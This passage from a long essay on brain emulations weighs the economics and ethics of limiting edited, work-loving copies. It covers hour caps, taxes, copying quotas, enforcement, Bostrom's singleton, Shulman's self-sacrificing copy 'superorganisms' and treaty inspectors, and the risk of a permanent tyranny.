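| Tax on edited labour, with subsidies for eudaemonic agents | The edited worker's financial advantage | Taxes people for motives they may not have chosen | Pass off edited workers as natural workaholics |
| Bargaining by clans | Undercutting between workers | Higher prices for clients | One clan breaks ranks |

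Bostrom thinks that preventing every dangerous type of mind from arising might require a static society that banned enhancement and experiment, which he considers undesirable in itself. He would accept narrower bans that are ethical, impose little burden and prevent a clear, specific harm. To enforce a ban on edits, inspectors would have to detect them. Hanson suggests that police could use short-lived copies to study private information and report only violations of the law. Such a copy might compare a worker's file with an older archive of the same mind. But years of ordinary experience also change a brain, and if nobody understands how the brain works, the inspector may be unable to tell an edit from an ordinary change, such as losing interest in a hobby.

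A cap on hours would be easier to check but would need careful wording. Under a cap of 12 hours of work a day, an edited lawyer who needs 6 hours of sleep and rest for every 18 of work could work for 12 hours, sleep and rest for 4, and pause for the other 8. Her hardware would cost $32 a day, so she would still break even at $2.67 an hour. If she ran at a thousand times human speed, she would finish her 12 hours of work in 43 seconds.

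The law could instead limit work to half of a mind's running time. The edited lawyer would then need $4 an hour, the same as an unedited one, and would gain no advantage from needing less sleep. Firms could still replace her every evening with a fresh copy that had never had leisure. If the law counted a whole clan's hours together, a thousand copies could work all day while one copy, running a thousand times as fast, took the leisure for all of them.

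A minimum wage protects unedited workers only while somebody hires them. At a minimum of $4 an hour, an unedited lawyer who works 12 hours only breaks even, while an edited one has money left to put towards another copy. The minimum would increase the reward for editing, as long as clients had work for the new copies.

Limiting copying would address the cause of low wages and could still let the population grow. Readers of *Superintelligence 18* discussed a yearly quota, tied to economic growth, on copies leaving their clans. If a similar quota covered all copying and the economy doubled every month, the population could double as often without lowering average income. But the same readers noted that clans would choose between running more copies and running fewer of them faster. A quota on the number of copies would encourage clans to run them faster, so it would have to cover total computing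 time.

Bostrom would tax uploads for outsourcing parts of their thinking rather than ban it, so that they would still outsource the tasks where doing so is most valuable. He would also subsidise eudaemonic minds, and he later suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents.

The same approach could apply to edited labour. At any given wage, the 18-hour lawyer earns 50% more per day than the 12-hour lawyer. If edited workers make up a share p of the workforce and the government pays all the revenue to the rest, the tax rate that gives everyone the same daily income is

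t = (1 − p)/3

The tax rate is close to a third when edited workers are rare, a sixth when they are half the workforce and about 3% when they are nine-tenths of it. These figures ignore any effect of the tax on wages. A tax introduced late can be very low because many people pay it and few receive the money, but unfortunately an edited majority would by then have to vote for it.

Clans could stop the race among their own members. If Dana and Iris belonged to one clan, their combined score would be 6 if both refused to edit themselves, 5 if one edited and 4 if both did, so a council that cared about the total would want both to refuse. Hanson expects clans to avoid having their members compete with each other, and he expects about a thousand clans to earn most wages. An agreement among a thousand clans would be easier to negotiate than one among billions of workers, but a single clan that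 broke it could make enough copies of its members to supply the whole market.

### What happened to limits on human hours

Britain's first factory laws, in 1802 and 1819, limited children's hours in textile mills but provided for no professional inspectors, and mill owners largely ignored them. An 1833 act provided for four inspectors. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Some owners then moved them in and out of the mill in relays over a day of up to 15 hours, so that an inspector could not tell how long any one person had worked. Parliament responded in 1850 by fixing the times of day when they could work.

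Using short-lived copies would resemble the relay system in British factories, where employers rotated workers in shifts. Inspectors would struggle to tell how long each copy had worked, because the copies would look alike and share memories. The British experience suggests choosing a limit that an inspector can check from outside. Total computing time in a data centre would probably be easier to measure than the hours or motives of each mind running there.

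American law mostly makes long hours expensive instead of forbidding them. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, employers owe covered workers 50% more for each hour beyond 40 a week. The act exempts practising lawyers, so it doesn't protect the associates that Landers and colleagues studied. Countries can also relax their limits when they face a rival, as Britain did in the First World War.

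### The case against limits

A limit on hours makes everything workers produce more expensive. If clients wanted a million hours of legal work a day, about 55,600 edited lawyers could supply it on hardware costing $2.7 million. Unedited lawyers would need $4 million of hardware, and clients would pay 50% more. If the limit applied to workers researching a disease, patients would wait longer for a cure.

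This cost also weakens the comparison with hockey. A helmet rule does little harm to anyone outside the game, but an agreement among lawyers not to undercut each other raises prices for their clients, as a cartel would. Dana and Iris's scores don't include the effect on clients. But many of those clients would themselves be emulations earning subsistence wages in trades with the same race, and cheaper contracts might not make up for the evenings they lose to it.

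Limits on copying would also mean fewer lives. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* said that using population limits to promise everyone plenty means plenty for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't yet. Suppose the available hardware could run a million minds with 2 units of well-being each, or a law could restrict it to 100,000 minds with 10 units each. Total well-being would be two million units without the law and one million with it. Someone who wants the greatest total should oppose this law, while someone who thinks that nobody loses by never being created can support it. Hanson adds that an emulation civilisation could be far better at preventing its own extinction, so a limit might also put future lives at risk.

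A ban would overrule people who sincerely want the edit in order to protect workers under pressure. The curious lawyer with savings, for example, harms nobody merely by enjoying contracts. Caps on hours have a similar problem even without edits. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) used records from Washington State and found that many workers would prefer longer hours than their employers provide. In *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, Kovvali and Masur (2025) argue that Americans work too hard, and they object that many occupations offer only full-time work or none, which suits some people and not others. They don't claim that the average worker works too hard.

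British law lets workers opt out of its 48-hour limit on the average working week, and it forbids employers to punish those who don't. A ban on edits with a similar waiver would still let a curious lawyer edit herself. But a client who hires her because she charges less isn't punishing the lawyers who refused, so signing the waiver could become a condition of finding work.

A better compromise might be to let a person edit herself but not sell copies of the edited mind. The curious lawyer could have the edit she wanted, but investors could not use copies of her to replace her profession. Dana and Iris would still feel pressure to edit themselves, because they compete with each other even if nobody makes copies. The rule would therefore do more to keep workers from being replaced than to keep them from editing themselves.

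### Whether the market would preserve leisure

An opponent of limits can also argue that they are unnecessary, because people who value minds that play and take evenings off can spend their own money on being such minds or supporting them. Governments don't usually tax investment just to make people spend their money now, so it may seem odd to tax work to subsidise leisure.

Bostrom replies that if the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, the market will provide too little of it. People can enjoy a public good without using it up, and nobody can keep it from those who haven't paid. Suppose a million people would each give $100 to ensure that such agents still exist in the distant future, and that a fund of $10 million could ensure it. Together they value the result at $100 million, ten times what it costs. But if each person's $10 raises the chance of success by only one in a million,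 that contribution is worth a hundredth of a cent to the person making it, so they all spend the money on something else.

The argument supports a subsidy better than a ban. Dana benefits from her own evening off, so most of its value is private, and the public good is only that minds like hers continue to exist. Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate other types, since many would be harmless or useful. He wants to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, even if their share falls. If edited workers made the economy 20 times as large, 10% of it would be worth twice the whole original economy.

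He also rejects the complaint that subsidies would prop up the unfit, because laws and institutions partly determine which types are fit. A subsidised lawyer who takes her evenings off could be as fit as one edited to love work.

His public-good argument depends on people caring whether such minds survive, and an edit could remove that concern along with the love of leisure. A fund that relied on yearly donations might then have fewer donors each year. An endowment would be safer if people paid for it before the edits became common and its trustees were not allowed to have the edit.

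## Whether limits could hold against those who ignore them

A country that limits copying can't stop its investors from renting computers abroad. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that if unrestrained competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents, only a "singleton" could prevent it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory.

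A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance of leading powers, or a moral code whose followers must favour one another, which gives everyone else a reason to join. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

### Selection among states

Suppose one country taxes edited labour so that its lawyers can have their evenings free. Bostrom assumes that such a policy lowers output, since competition would favour it anyway if it maximised output. Countries that care only about output then grow faster, and in the long run the country with the tax becomes marginal, disappears or repeals it. The tax prevents selection among the country's own workers but not among countries. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could accept lower output indefinitely.

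Bostrom rejects the alternative of preventing work-driven minds from arising, because some people already have such motives and others could develop them. He would use prevention only as a supplement, such as laws against building powerful AI whose goals are hostile to human values.

A limit on copying would avoid part of this problem, because a natural workaholic who can't copy herself is only one hard-working lawyer. But the limit would have to apply everywhere she could rent a computer.

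### How fast a lax country could pull ahead

Shulman expects rules on emulations to put any country that adopts them alone at a disadvantage. If economies double every few weeks, a country that permits what others forbid could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. The others might then drop their rules, or the lax country might impose its values on them. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's baseline is an economy that doubles at least once a month, compared with about once every 15 years today.

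In an invented example, ten countries start with equal economies. Nine adopt strict limits and double every eight weeks, while the tenth has no limits and doubles every four. After t weeks, the lax economy divided by the other nine combined is

R = 2^(t/8) / 9

The lax country starts with 10% of world output and has about 24% after 12 weeks and half after 25 weeks. After a year, its economy is ten times as large as all the others combined. If the doubling times were 15 and 30 years, it would take 95 years to reach half.

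Limits that halve the growth rate are severe, though. Under milder limits that let the strict countries double every 4.4 weeks, the lax one would need about 2.7 years to catch up with them combined. Hanson thinks the era of emulations might last only a year or two, so mild limits could outlast it. Governments could also react faster than they do now. Emulated diplomats running at a thousand times human speed would have about 230 subjective years to negotiate in the first 12 weeks.

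A country that limits its workers may produce less and still grow as fast as a lax one. If the lax country can spend its extra output on more computers, its lead compounds. But if it has run out of power or cooling, working its people 50% harder raises its output by 50% only once, which would take a country with 10% of world output to about 14%. Shulman similarly distinguishes between using each worker only at her daily peak, which might multiply output once, and experimenting on copies, which could keep raising it. A country that banned edits to make workers love work but allowed other research might therefore lose less ground than one that banned all experiments.

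### Whether the smaller power must lose

A country can still let its lawyers take evenings off even if its share of world output has fallen to a thousandth, provided that richer countries don't take its property. Bostrom fears that work-driven agents might seize such property in a coup or persuade governments to pass unfair laws that take it. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what people already owned, and those who grew faster would reach most unclaimed territory first.

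Cheap defence would help, but perhaps not for long. Suppose both sides in the example spend the same fraction of their output on arms, and an attacker must spend ten times as much as the defenders to win. The leisured countries are then safe for about a year. If the attacker must spend a thousand times as much, they are safe for about two years. The hundredfold improvement in defence adds only a year because the lax country keeps growing faster. If growth stopped while they were still safe, the same advantage could protect them indefinitely. A small country could also protect itself by threatening retaliation, since it would only need to be able to do enough damage to make an attack not worthwhile.

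Bostrom himself gives a reason why leisured agents, though less efficient, might survive a war. People, unlike plants, can form alliances, and he sees no reason to expect all the leisured agents on one side and all the work-driven agents on the other. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, using mind scans to prove their commitment and control over their own motives to stay loyal. When war broke out, rival coalitions would bargain for anyone still uncommitted. Some leisured agents might strike good deals with the coalition that went on to win, whose members would be unable to betray them.

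They would have to bargain early, while they still had enough resources to be worth recruiting. Bostrom also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. He considers the war a wasteful and risky detour, because the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, which people could have created without fighting.

This reply shows how broadly he uses "singleton". If any lasting arrangement that restrains competition counts as a singleton, then the claim that only a singleton could restrain competition is partly true by definition. It establishes only that the restraint must last and cover every serious competitor, which a treaty with good inspections might achieve without a world government.

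### Copies who would die for the group

Shulman calls a group of related copies a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thinks short-lived copies of a worker, saved at the best moment of its day, might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Such copies would accept deletion if they belonged to a superorganism, but would try to escape if they cared mainly about their own survival.

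Some people may already be close to accepting it. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He also suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to die a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her commitments.

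Such groups would be dangerous enemies because the threat of retaliation might not deter them. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy a rival completely but bring retaliation that killed 90% of the attacking side. People who care about their own lives would regard this as a disaster, but members of a superorganism could replace their dead on new hardware built with captured resources, and would consider the losses no worse than an ordinary working day's deletions. A leisured country that relied on retaliation would therefore be least safe against the rivals that Shulman expects competition to produce.

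The same willingness to be deleted could make these copies excellent treaty inspectors. Two states that distrust each other could contribute copies to a joint team and run it inside software whose code both could read. The inspectors would be limited to short, public messages, to leave no room for hidden codes, and any one of them could warn the world of a violation. The states would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, erasing anything they had learned about a country's defences, so that it could admit them without helping its enemies.

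Shulman thinks superorganisms would want such a treaty because, in an unrestrained race, each might have to adopt edits that raised output but risked insanity or changed values. They could form a singleton by combining enough inspection teams.

But they might agree too late to protect anyone's leisure. If superorganisms had already displaced most other workers, a treaty among them would protect what their members valued, which might not include free time. Shulman acknowledges that competition could make emulations' values quite inhuman before they coordinated. He suggests that we might do best to select and test the first emulations carefully, so that any later singleton starts from values closer to ours.

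### Why Hanson doubts that superorganisms would take over

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that shared values are common in small groups and rare in large ones. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a family do, and a firm's employees share them more than a nation's citizens do. The values of a large system's parts may diverge as the parts adapt to different conditions, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of effort. He expects loyal groups to become, at most, somewhat larger than they are now. He also notes that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

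He thinks ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the gains Shulman describes. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay to keep running. It wouldn't need to love its clan to keep this agreement. Clans would need property law anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving their members, and applying the same law inside a clan would cost little more.

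This is a good answer about production, because an employer who wants an hour's work from a short-lived copy only needs the copy to accept the terms, without being devoted to a larger cause. The answer is weaker for war, since there is no court above states to enforce contracts between them.

Hanson's point about drift also applies less to inspectors than to a whole economy. Inspectors would do one narrow job, and their employers could reset them every evening before their values changed. But inspectors who forgot what they learned each day might be poor at catching people who kept inventing new ways to cheat. A reader of Hanson's post commented that the members need not agree about much, as long as each puts the orders of a particular chain of command above its own life.

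### What inspectors would have to find

Hanson has long held that limits on copying would need very strong enforcement. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes wanted governments to slow the change if the economy began to double every couple of weeks. He considered change that fast dangerous and undemocratic. Hanson answered that wages could stay far above the cost of making uploads only if governments kept the vast majority of uploads from existing, which would take population controls far more "Draconian" than China's at the time.

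Inspectors could look for the power that uploads use, though this would work better for large groups than for small ones. In a 1994 essay, Hanson imagines uploads with bodies 7 mm tall, each running at about 260 times human speed on 16 watts. Billions could live in one high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large power stations, which would be hard to hide. But a thousand would need only 16 kilowatts, about as much as eight electric heaters, and could do as much thinking as 260,000 people at ordinary speed.

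These figures assume computers far better than today's. On 2026 hardware, a single emulation would need at least 10,000 graphics processors, so hiding even one would be hard. Inspection would therefore be easiest in the early years, when inspectors could count data centres. Later they might have to inspect minds and private buildings. They could perhaps ignore a hidden workshop with a thousand uploads if it couldn't keep growing, and growth would show up in its power use.

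A limit that held for a while and then failed could make matters worse. In a passage that Hughes quotes, Hanson warns that computers would keep improving while politicians delayed uploading, so the first people to upload would have a bigger advantage when the delay ended. Hanson concludes that faster progress might be fairer. Someone who wants limits could instead conclude that a limit on copying should come with a limit on the computers that run the copies.

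### Competitors who don't want a truce

The two emulated lawyers edit themselves only because each fears the other, so both would gain from a truce. In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers such races the easier problem because nobody in them wants the waste. He is optimistic that people could avoid many of them by coordinating. His talk concerns a distant future in which advanced AI does the work, but his distinctions also apply to edited workers.

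He thinks the harder problem is whether good values are themselves a handicap. They are not under what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, because a person with good values can copy whatever her ruthless rivals do and use the gains for different ends. A lawyer, for example, could work as hard as any workaholic and save her holiday for later.

The assumption fails when the winning strategy uses up what she was competing for, or requires things she refuses to do, such as lying or making others suffer. Carlsmith's main example is "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn up a galaxy if doing so got them to the next one 1% faster. Somebody who wanted to live in that galaxy wouldn't burn it, so she would reach the next one later. She also couldn't negotiate a slower race, since the locusts would have nothing to gain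 from one.

A lawyer edited to love contracts is not a locust, because she has no wish for more copies of herself. She would oppose a cap on her hours but might accept a limit on copying if it kept her in work. An edit that made her want as many copies as possible would bring her much closer to being one. A treaty that had to ban something quickly might therefore do better to ban edits that create a desire to multiply than edits that make work pleasant.

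How much harm locusts could do depends partly on whether defence beats attack in space. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that it mostly does, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. He also thinks a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, because building good spaceships would require great intelligence, and consciousness might come with it. But he thinks the best futures would still require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least when it involves locust-like values.

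### A majority that wants to keep the rules

Laws need less policing when most people support them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask how humans could keep some rights and property among far more numerous digital minds. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to preserve the arrangement. These minds would design later generations to uphold it.

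"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" supports compromise with an example in which digital minds that are very good at turning resources into well-being receive 99.99% of all resources, and humans receive the other 0.01%. Somebody who wants to maximize total well-being would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be so large. People who value leisure could seek a similar deal, in which they are guaranteed a small share of a fast-growing economy and agree not to restrict the rest.

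Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans. They think governments would probably restrict reproduction if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. People who duplicated themselves might have to share one vote with their duplicates.

A deal of this kind still depends on the majority's continued support, and the proposal secures that support by choosing its members' motives. Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies to the worry that this is wrong. The first is that programmers who build a mind must give it some preferences, since there may be no natural default. The second is that they might be able to do this without leaving the mind with suppressed wishes that conflict with those preferences. Neither reply works well for emulations.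 A copied human has a default, the person she was before the edit, and the new loyalty may have to suppress many of her old wishes. A government could avoid this problem by copying people who already believed in the rules, but it would then be selecting the electorate to suit itself.

### When the enforcer is the danger

Competition between states removes some bad governments as well as some good customs. Bostrom points out that when a state stagnates, its rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and it can learn from better-run societies what to change. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last forever.

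Shulman's inspectors show how this might happen. With cheap copies, a government could assign a loyal officer to watch every resident. He writes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human rulers have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Commanders could restore a copy from the same file each morning, so it would never have time to develop doubts. The joint teams would protect the states in a treaty from one another, but not residents if all the states agreed to oppress them.

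A well-meaning singleton could also make a mistake permanent. Suppose its founders ban work-loving edits because they wrongly believe that edited workers are secretly miserable. With the ban in force everywhere, nobody could ever meet a happy edited worker and reconsider. The founders could also wrongly decide that some efficient kind of mind is conscious, subsidise it, and slowly fill the world with minds that feel nothing.

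Bostrom suggests some protection against such errors. A singleton could choose to do little more than enforce a few basic laws, and it could preserve different societies in different regions. It could also allow experiments, because it could still intervene if one threatened its constitution. But it would have to keep enough power to stop any experiment, and whoever held that power could misuse it at any time.

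Carlsmith warns that people tend to compare unrestrained competition with their favourite version of central control, which may not be the version they get. The commenter's figure allows a rough but fairer comparison. If leaving locusts alone would lose 20% of the future's value, and a permanent tyranny would be worth nothing, then an enforcer with more than a one in five chance of becoming such a tyranny is worse than no enforcer. The acceptable chance is lower if the enforcer might also fail to stop the locusts, and higher if attack is easier than the commenter expects. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these chances.

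Bostrom calls it a separate question whether people should start building a singleton now, because a singleton would reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of global and permanent oppression. But he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. If he is right, people who refuse to help design a singleton may still get one, built by whoever manages it first.
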